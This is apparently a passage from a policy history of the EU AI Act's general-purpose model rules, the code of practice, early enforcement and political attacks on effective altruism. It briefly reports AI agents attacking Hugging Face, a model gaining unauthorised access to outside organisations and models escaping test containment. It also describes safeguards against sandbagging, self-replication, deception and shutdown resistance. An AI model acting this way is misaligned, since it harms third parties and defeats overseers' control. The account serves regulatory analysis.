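FLI hired its first two EU staff in 2021: Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, and Risto Uuk, who had done research support for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In January 2022 they advertised for a colleague on effective altruism's online forum and named reducing the "(existential) risk" of increasingly powerful AI as one of their two priorities.

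The two had already engaged with Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and a few other member states. At a parliamentary hearing in March 2022, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, asked that general-purpose systems be required to meet Article 15 of the draft, which set accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity standards for high-risk systems. Two months later, France's draft contained those three standards, and FLI announced in its newsletter that "France backs major FLI position".

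The match makes it plausible that FLI had some influence, but FLI also had an incentive to claim credit. Many member states had commented on the Slovenian article, and several parliamentary committees had their own proposals. The three standards were already in the Commission's original text, so extending them to general-purpose systems was a fairly obvious step.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also offered legislators finished wording in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which proposed a definition and three new articles. Developers would have had to meet Article 15 in full and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible, consider foreseeable misuse, and pass an assessment by an outside body before selling their systems. The paper cited a language model's bias against Muslims and the costs that European companies would bear if American developers had no duties, rather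 than the risk of human extinction. The argument about costs came from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI.

Just before the French draft appeared, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a workshop for parliamentary assistants with Lilian Edwards of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. FLI also runs a popular reference website about the Act. Visitors could mistake the site for an official one because of its address, but its *About us* page identifies FLI as the owner.

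According to a summary by NEWS.am, Politico reported in late 2022 that FLI had influenced some of the Act's most controversial parts and that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative Axel Voss, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and praised their expertise, though he thought they sometimes worried too much about technology. FLI noted in its 2022 paper that Voss had suggested a version of its definition in a draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee. Voss's office clearly listened to FLI, but it is unclear who thought of the definition first.

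### Parliament's rules for foundation models

Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, so FLI's pause letter of March 2023 did not put the subject on its agenda. By then Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Voss objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

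Companies lobbied hard against the idea. In its report *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 67 meetings on AI between lobbyists and members of Parliament in March alone. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Microsoft told the Commission that month that regulation should focus on the risk of applications "and not on the technology". OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before it released ChatGPT. That approach would have left most of the duties to the businesses that used the companies' models.

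Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October 2023. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten was with civil society groups. The imbalance was greater at the Commission, where senior officials held 84 meetings with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff, almost as many as all civil society groups together.

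The technology industry's declared lobbying budgets had risen from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had three people in Brussels. The Future Society, which also worked on the model rules, declared the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists. The two non-profits' spending is harder to compare because the EU stopped requiring non-commercial organisations to declare a lobbying budget in September 2021, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024).

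Corporate Europe Observatory's figures make it hard to argue that a few effective altruists had captured EU policymaking. However, the figures cover all AI meetings, not just those about general-purpose models, and the lobbyists may not have persuaded anyone they met.

Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, created a category of "foundation models" instead of classifying general-purpose systems as high-risk. The term came from Stanford and refers to models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Article 28b of the position would have required developers to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have had to disclose that their models' output was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

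Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the softer approach to lobbying. That is plausible, though Voss's objection was reasonable and could have been raised without any lobbying. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, complained that Parliament's new rules were much narrower than its earlier work on general-purpose systems.

### Supporters with other reasons

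In April 2023, *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) argued that the Act should not exempt general-purpose AI. Kak and Myers West led the group of researchers who wrote the brief for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. The group included Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of effective altruism and its fears of extinction. More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief. The Mozilla Foundation quoted Amba Kak as saying that the EU should set a precedent by regulating these models as "high risk", which was stricter than what Parliament adopted.

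FLI had worked with civil society groups before ChatGPT's release. According to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), FLI published a letter in October 2022 in which ten civil society organisations, including EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom, asked for developers to have duties that applied before their systems reached the market. Digital rights groups concerned about discrimination and surveillance could support the same amendment as people worried about extinction.

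Many downstream businesses also had a financial reason to support requirements on foundation models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small and medium-sized enterprises, wanted them because its members would otherwise be responsible for technology they had not built and could not inspect. Governments that wanted to protect European business would have found this argument harder to dismiss in a trilogue than a warning about extinction.

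Corporate Europe Observatory shared The Citizens' view that talk of existential risk had helped the largest companies. Some executives may well have used it for that purpose. But in the debate over the Act, Google and Microsoft tried to narrow duties that FLI tried to extend.

### Tiers, Mistral and the November revolt

The trilogues on Parliament's text began in the summer of 2023. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording for dozens of provisions. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt models that developers had not put on the market. FLI, by contrast, asked in the *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) for outside assessment of every general-purpose system and for "know your customer" checks, which would require developers to monitor how customers used a system and cut off dangerous users.

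FLI also opposed regulating foundation models separately from other general-purpose systems. It feared that a developer might avoid the stricter category by stopping European companies from building on its model. The negotiators instead moved towards tiers based on how capable a model was.

On 27 September 2023 The Future Society proposed three tiers in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*. The lowest covered generative AI systems, with more than 400 providers, the middle covered ordinary general-purpose AI models, and the highest covered cutting-edge models from about ten companies. The Future Society suggested using training compute to estimate how general a model's abilities were until someone found a better measure.

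Within three weeks Spain, which then held the Council presidency, was circulating its own three-tier plan. It combined transparency duties for all foundation models with additional duties for "very capable" ones, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The two plans are very similar, but Parliament had already proposed different duties for different kinds of model, and the legal scholar Philipp Hacker had proposed three layers before that. Microsoft wrote on 13 October, four days before the Spanish plan became public, that the Act should cover only the most capable models, so a strict top tier was also a way to spare developers of less capable ones.

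France became the main opponent of the model rules it had helped to start. In May 2022, when its officials first proposed to regulate general-purpose systems, no French company hoped to compete with OpenAI. Mistral AI started a year later and raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and one of Mistral's founding advisers, wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies complained of disproportionate costs and liability.

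Mistral had 18 employees, so its worry about paperwork was understandable. Stanford's research centre for foundation models judged that most of the basic disclosures would cost little because developers already collected the information (Stanford CRFM, 2023). Its estimate left out legal fees, which might have been a large expense for such a small company.

Germany, where Aleph Alpha was building its own models, moved towards the French position, as did Italy. On 10 November the three governments refused stricter rules for foundation models, which halted the negotiations (Bareis, 2023). They wanted developers to regulate themselves through a code of conduct. A week later, German and French industry federations wrote to the negotiators to oppose the tiers, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

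The three governments had argued that the EU should regulate finished products, as it did in other areas. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, FLI replied that OpenAI sold access to its models as products. FLI also pointed out that X had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, and that the "model cards" the governments proposed, short documents describing a model, were already common in the industry. This second argument was the stronger one, because a code without legal force would have added little to what companies had already promised.

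By this time, many others had joined FLI in demanding rules for models. Stanford CRFM listed the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, Open Future and Europe's creative industries among them, along with Yoshua Bengio, whose institute had received a grant from Open Philanthropy. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing (2023). Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour marathon of talks (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, 2024). Weeks earlier, Corporate Europe Observatory had declared that the companies had largely prevented the requirements on foundation models, but the deal restored binding duties.

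### Articles 51 to 56

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models are in Articles 51 to 56. They have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models that were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to Chambers and Partners.

Article 53 requires the developer of every GPAI model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give businesses the information they need to build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

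Under Article 51, a model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". A model is presumed to have these if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if other evidence, such as its test results or number of business users, shows comparable capabilities or impact. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

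Article 55 sets extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. Article 56 leaves the practical details to a code of practice.

Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic technical information, do not have to supply the documentation or appoint a representative. They must still follow the copyright rules and publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Mozilla Foundation had wanted small companies and non-profits releasing advanced open models to be able to ask for some duties to be waived.

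The EU's compute threshold is lower than California's, so the EU covers some developers that California does not. Training a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations. That is three times the EU's threshold but less than a third of California's 10^26. If the developer had no larger model, SB 53 would not apply, even if the company were in San Francisco. Once the company offered the model in Europe, it would have all the duties in Articles 53 and 55, even if it published the weights.

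When the EU chose its threshold, GPT-4 was the largest publicly known model, and training it had taken an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^25 covered a model that millions of people were using, while 10^26 would have covered only future models.

### What FLI asked for and what the Act says

Some of FLI's wording closely resembles the official texts, but in each case it has another plausible source.

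| FLI's wording | Official wording | Another source |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 on "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" (March 2022) | The same three standards in France's draft (May 2022) | The Commission's 2021 rules for high-risk systems |
| "irrespective of how it is placed on the market" (July 2023) | "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | The Council's and Parliament's drafts, which FLI said it had combined |
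| Risks to "society as a whole" (July 2023) | Effects on "the society as a whole", in the definition of systemic risk | The EU's Digital Services Act, which FLI cited |

FLI was good at finding language that legislators had already accepted and extending it to powerful models, which makes it almost impossible to prove authorship from the wording. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the final deal to the substance of Parliament's position, the structure of the Council's, and parts of two earlier EU laws on digital services and markets.

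FLI's more distinctive requests mostly failed. The Act lets developers evaluate their own models instead of requiring approval from an outside body before release. It has no general requirement that developers check what customers do with a model. It imposes the heaviest duties only on the top tier of models, whereas FLI wanted strong duties for all general-purpose systems. The notification rule partly meets FLI's request that developers tell regulators about systems still under development.

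### Is compute a fair measure of risk?

Google opposed a compute threshold before negotiators had agreed on one. In a paper for governments, Google (2023) wrote that any extra tier should depend on tests of what models could do, "not compute, user number or training data". It compared the proposed approach to inspecting how a manufacturer builds a car instead of crash-testing it. Google also wanted voluntary codes to set the tests and precautions, which would have given the companies a large say in which of them the law covered.

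Researchers with no commercial stake also had doubts about a compute threshold. In an essay written during the trilogues, Stanford CRFM (2023) conceded that people know how to measure compute and that developers can estimate it before training, when they can still prepare for the rules. The Centre for Future Generations later cited its measurability when urging governments at the Seoul summit to recognise 10^25 as a common threshold.

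The essay's main objection was that compute measures the resources a developer puts into a model, not the model's effects on people. More compute reliably makes a language model better at predicting the next word, but nobody had shown that compute predicted its results on tests of risk. Compute also doesn't measure how widely people use a model. Image generators had already contributed to AI-made pornography, although they needed far less compute than leading language models. A threshold low enough to include them would also include many language models of little concern. Methods such as prompting a model to reason step by step can also greatly improve its abilities while adding almost nothing to its training compute.

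The essay argued that it would be better to measure a model's actual impact. The Digital Services Act gives its strictest duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a similar rule could be based on the number of people using applications built on a model. The essay acknowledged that nobody had a system for counting these users, and that developers would not learn which rules applied to a model until after its release.

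Whether the number of users or compute is the better measure depends on the harm. Bias in a model that sorts job applications does more harm as more employers use it, so the number of users is a good measure. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even with a single user, so regulators who waited for it to become popular would act too late. Capability tests would be the best measure of that danger, but the essay's author, whose centre had designed a well-known set of AI tests, thought that they were not ready in 2023. Compute was a defensible choice for people worried mainly about catastrophe, though it served those concerned mostly with discrimination poorly.

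The Act addresses some of these objections by using compute as a first filter. The Commission can add a widely used or unusually capable model below the threshold and can accept that a model above it is harmless. It can also raise the threshold to exclude ordinary models that will pass 10^25 as computing gets cheaper, or lower it to include dangerous models that will fall below 10^25 as training gets more efficient. No single number can do both, so officials will increasingly have to judge individual models.

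### Credit for the model rules

EU institutions wrote the rules. Slovenia's presidency introduced the subject, France's proposed duties, Parliament added specific rules for foundation models, and the Commission and Spain kept the tiers when three governments wanted to drop them. FLI supplied arguments and draft wording at several of these steps. The Future Society may have contributed more to the tiers, but its blueprint mentions no tie to effective altruism, and its work should not be credited to the movement without evidence of one.

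The movement's influence on the compute threshold was indirect. In 2023, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, which Open Philanthropy has funded, and his co-authors suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations. Biden's executive order used the same figure that October. Negotiators in Brussels were already discussing compute by then, and they later chose a threshold ten times lower. Because the talks were closed, it is hard to tell who proposed that figure.

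The EU would have regulated these models without effective altruism. ChatGPT would have made lawmakers address them in 2023, and AI Now, EDRi and the small businesses all wanted developers to have duties. Copyright holders had their own reasons to demand the training summary. FLI probably contributed most by pressing the case in 2021 and 2022, when few politicians were interested, so that the Council already had a text on general-purpose systems when ChatGPT appeared. The tier for systemic risk owes more to the movement's concerns. Without those concerns, the EU might well have copied the Digital Services Act and reserved its strictest duties for the models with the most users.

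## The EU code of practice and the start of enforcement

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce their risks, but it leaves the choice of tests and the acceptable level of risk to a code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Two of the nine outside experts who led the work on the code's safety chapter had ties to institutes that Open Philanthropy had funded. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties under the Act on 2 August 2026 and sent its first questions to developers that month.

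### Why the Act left the detail to a code

EU product law usually relies on technical standards for this kind of detail, but nobody had yet written them for general-purpose models. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) describes the code as a way for companies to comply until standards exist. Experts can also revise a code much faster than the EU's three institutions can amend a law.

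Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that does not sign must show compliance with the Act by other means. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also from the Commission, says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. But the code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could still lose a case.

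### The people who wrote it

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened the drafting of the code on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society. It had already received almost 430 submissions. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains that the Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups from applicants. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the chapter on safety and security.

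| Subject | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risks | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; Alexander Zacherl, formerly of the UK institute and DeepMind |
| Reducing risks | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal and Mila | Daniel Privitera, KIRA Center in Berlin; Nitarshan Rajkumar, Cambridge, formerly of the British government |
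| Companies' internal governance | Marietje Schaake, Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament | Markus Anderljung, formerly GovAI's deputy director; Anka Reuel, Stanford |

Of the nine experts, only Anderljung and Bengio have documented links to effective altruism's funders, through Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI and Mila. Those grants were not specifically for work on the code. The Commission's biographies list the experts' posts but not their grants, so the other seven could have similar links.

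The experts' shared work on government testing is easier to see. Rajkumar and Zacherl had helped build the UK institute, and Privitera was the lead writer of the international AI safety report that Bengio chairs. Schaake had instead spent ten years in the European Parliament working on trade, foreign and technology policy.

Companies had better access to these experts than anyone else. The AI Office invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs, under a rule against revealing who had said what, and gave the other participants only high-level minutes. Caroli and Uuk call this understandable, since the companies would have to carry out the rules, but complain that civil society had no equivalent. Uuk's employer, FLI, took part in the drafting and had an interest in equal access. The Commission's description of the process confirms the separate workshops.

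### How the drafts changed

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), the experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. They had planned to finish in April. Caroli and Uuk attribute the delay partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration.

The third draft, published by the European Commission (2025), contained 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final chapter has 10. The number of commitments is a poor measure of how demanding the text is, because one commitment can contain many duties.

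The treatment of fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, is a better guide to what the drafters thought important. In 2023 Parliament wanted every developer of a foundation model to address foreseeable risks to these rights. The third draft listed these risks among further ones that companies might consider, and members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made the protection voluntary. The final text is somewhat firmer. A company must take such risks into account when it decides which systemic risks its model poses, but it may conclude that none of them qualify. It must always assess four others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

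The choice of these four risks suits people who worry mainly about catastrophes, including effective altruists. The Act's definition of systemic risk also helps explain it. The definition covers dangers specific to the most capable models, and discrimination against job applicants isn't one of them, because a small, old model can do that too. The Commission seems to read the duty more broadly than the code's list. When enforcement began, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

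Both sides were still complaining in the final weeks. Civil society groups objected to the industry's influence, and members of Parliament warned the Commission not to weaken the text further. On 30 June 2025, 33 founders and investors called the code incomplete. Three days later, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. One of them, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem, and his company later signed the code.

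### What the safety chapter requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for each developer to write a framework for managing systemic risks, much as SB 53 does in California, and to apply it to each new model before release.

The company starts by identifying the risks. Besides the four compulsory ones, it looks for others in areas such as public health and democratic processes. For each risk, it describes scenarios in which the harm could happen.

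Next the developer tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Testers must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. The appendices, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations. This addresses a common complaint of outside testers, who often get a model only shortly before release.

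The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. It defines "tiers" of capability that it can measure, including at least one that the model has not reached, and adds a safety margin. Suppose a company requires stricter safeguards for any model that can complete half of a set of simulated network attacks, and its new model completes 45 percent. With a margin of ten percentage points, the company must treat the model as having reached the tier, but with a margin of three points it need not. The company chooses both the tier and the margin, but must justify them to the AI Office.

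If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has reduced that risk. It can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access only to customers it has checked. It must also protect the model's weights from theft. At a minimum, it should plan for an attack by about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. It should also plan for insiders, which under the code include AI models.

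The code also requires independent evaluators to test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than an earlier one that has already been through the process, or the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. A developer that finds nobody qualified must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. After release, the developer must give some outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

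Before release the developer sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead. It can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if the Office trusts its good faith. It must also report serious incidents that its model caused or contributed to, within a deadline that runs from the day it learns of the model's involvement:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
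- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

### Who signed

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as many small developers that the safety chapter probably does not cover. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

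Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The company announced that it "supports AI safety", as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported, but it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. At least one company therefore found the chapter closest to effective altruism's concerns easier to accept than the rest of the code.

Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has the same legal duties as the signatories and must prove by other means that it meets them.

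### The AI Office and its powers

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to correct faults. In extreme cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

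These powers are useful only if the AI Office has people who understand the models. When the code appeared, its safety chairs praised the Office's technical staff but said there were too few. They wanted 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They pointed out that the UK institute, which had no rules to enforce, had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying unusually well and hiring quickly. They also complained that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow developments in frontier AI.

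The Office has since gained some expertise. It has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Part-time advisers cannot replace permanent staff, but they can question a developer's evidence. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself. The chairs had also asked for an anonymous whistleblower channel, and the Office now has one, described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

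The workload may grow faster than the staff. The chairs wrote the chapter for an expected 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or make exemptions easier to obtain.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right, because his firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office.

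One set of requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. It is unclear whether the recipients had to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding. But it also says that companies need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system, though any answer they give must be accurate. The letters Mätzler describes were titled "Simple request for information", but they concerned models, which the Act covers in separate provisions.

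In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a summit in Dublin that the Office had started enforcing the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that linked the requests to two summer incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. But the subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin were the same ones the August letters had covered.

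The Office sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said both companies had answered the earlier requests and reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

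Her last remark points to a weakness in any reporting duty, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. Still, the European rule has produced more information than California's, which did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

The Commission may not have the legal power to punish either company for these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so many lawyers think it does not cover the incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad interpretation will lead to legal disputes.

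The official's view is sensible in practice, since an attack on a real company is no longer just a laboratory test. However, the exemption depends on the model's stage of development and has no clear exception for accidents. The code covers development, because signatories promised to manage risks throughout a model's life and to keep it in isolated test environments. A voluntary code cannot extend the law, but it makes it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to argue that nobody expected them to contain a model during testing.

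As of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. In November, Virkkunen described a formal investigation as only a possible next step.

### What the Omnibus delayed

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed most rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

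Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as the Commission had announced when it published the code. The Omnibus did not delay it, and published summaries of the package mention no change to the duties themselves. The chief executives who wrote in July 2025 therefore got a delay for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models.

As a result, the EU is enforcing its rules on catastrophic risks before its rules on software that screens job applicants. People who worry about present harms have good reason to be unhappy with that order. But European companies had asked for both delays, so the order is weak evidence that effective altruists persuaded the EU to put distant dangers first.

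### Does the code require more than companies already did?

Many leading developers had already published safety frameworks, as they had promised in Seoul. Caroli and Uuk add that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, acknowledged that the code largely matches best practice. However, CSET, a Georgetown research centre that Open Philanthropy helped fund, says the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

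These judgements partly reflect different purposes. Caroli and Uuk wanted to show that companies had no excuse for seeking a delay, so they emphasised how little would change. They also compared the code with the leading companies' practices. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that several other developers had published no framework and that many descriptions of new models left out safety tests entirely. For those developers, the code was a large change.

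Some duties were new even for the leading companies, which must now give a regulator an unredacted account of their tests, let outsiders examine each significantly more dangerous model, and meet fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. Previously, a company could abandon such practices whenever a rival did. It can still leave the code, but it would then have to convince the AI Office that its alternative measures were good enough.

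The code is weak because it leaves the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, to the developer. It also requires public summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce risk, so outsiders may learn little about how a company applied its limits. The events of 2026 count against this approach, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code before their models broke out of their tests. However, the Commission could not yet impose fines then, so the incidents do not show how companies behave when it can.

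### The movement's share in the code

The AI Office organised the code, and the nine experts wrote its safety chapter under heavy pressure from companies. Anderljung and Bengio had documented institutional links to EA funding, but no public record shows which expert wrote which passage. Bengio had his own reasons to worry about loss of control and was probably the best-qualified person to chair a group on reducing AI risks. The movement's donors had helped fund the research field from which the Commission recruited, as they had in London.

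Several ideas that EA-linked groups had promoted survived the drafting. Loss of control is one of the four risks that the code requires developers to assess, and its listed causes or signs include self-replication, deception and resistance to shutdown. The code also requires some of the outside assessment that FLI had failed to get into the Act, although the evaluators cannot stop a release.

The EU would have had a code of practice even without the effective altruism (EA) movement, because Article 56 of the AI Act provided for one. The code would very probably have covered weapons and cyberattacks, which worried security services, and the companies' own frameworks would have supplied much of its structure. Experts from digital rights groups might have made discrimination a risk that developers had to assess and given loss of control less space. Requiring outside evaluations would have been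 harder without the small group of independent testers that EA donors had supported, since the code exempts developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

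## The campaign against effective altruism in AI policy

Opponents of the EU's rules argued mainly about costs, competition and fundamental rights, while critics of AI regulation in the United States increasingly attacked its supporters. Technology investors began to blame effective altruism in 2023, and by September 2026 the Defense Department was posting a slogan against the movement. Critics have found many real ties between EA donors and groups that campaign for AI safety, but they often treat such ties as proof of a conspiracy.

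### The first critics

In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed "existential risk" among the ideas that had turned people against technology. A month later OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, then reinstated him within five days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, had worked for Open Philanthropy, and some investors blamed effective altruism for the crisis. That December, *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult* (Bordelon 2023) reported in Politico that it was becoming common to call the movement a cult. Andreessen's firm fought SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill's opponents mostly attacked the duties and costs it would impose.

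Critics on the left disliked the movement because, like The Citizens in Britain, they thought it distracted governments from harms that AI was already doing. AlgorithmWatch made a moderate version of this argument in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously, but objects when superintelligence gets most of the attention while existing models already need rules. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 was much harsher in March 2026. It told readers not to glorify Anthropic for resisting the Pentagon, and quoted Timnit Gebru's description of effective altruists as "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics".

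Both the investors and critics such as Gebru used the word "cult", but the investors wanted fewer rules for AI companies and the critics wanted more.

The investors' side gained power when Trump returned to office. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. In July, Fortune (2025) described the signing of Trump's AI plan as a victory lap for the "accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible. Their leader in Washington was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

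### Sacks's two charges

In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage. Axios' *New AI battle* linked the dispute to state AI laws. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on these laws, which Anthropic called "too blunt". After that proposal failed, Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

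A month later, Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had spent $1 billion to make Americans distrust AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He cited as evidence a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

The poll is weak evidence for Sacks's argument. China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect what people think of a new technology. Sacks would have needed to show that American opinion worsened when or where the donors spent their money. In the same article, Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the good counterpoint that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which were not the dangers the billionaires talked about. Open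 Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks, and that leaders of both parties shared its view of them.

### From the Pentagon dispute to the September memo

The Defense Department first used the label in a contract dispute. In February 2026, when Anthropic would not lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Pete Hegseth accused it of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". *Department of War*, a post on the movement's forum, reproduces his statement, which also refers to "defective altruism". But people can oppose the mass surveillance of citizens without being effective altruists. One forum user pointed out that Anthropic objected only to using autonomous weapons before they were reliable, not to the weapons on principle.

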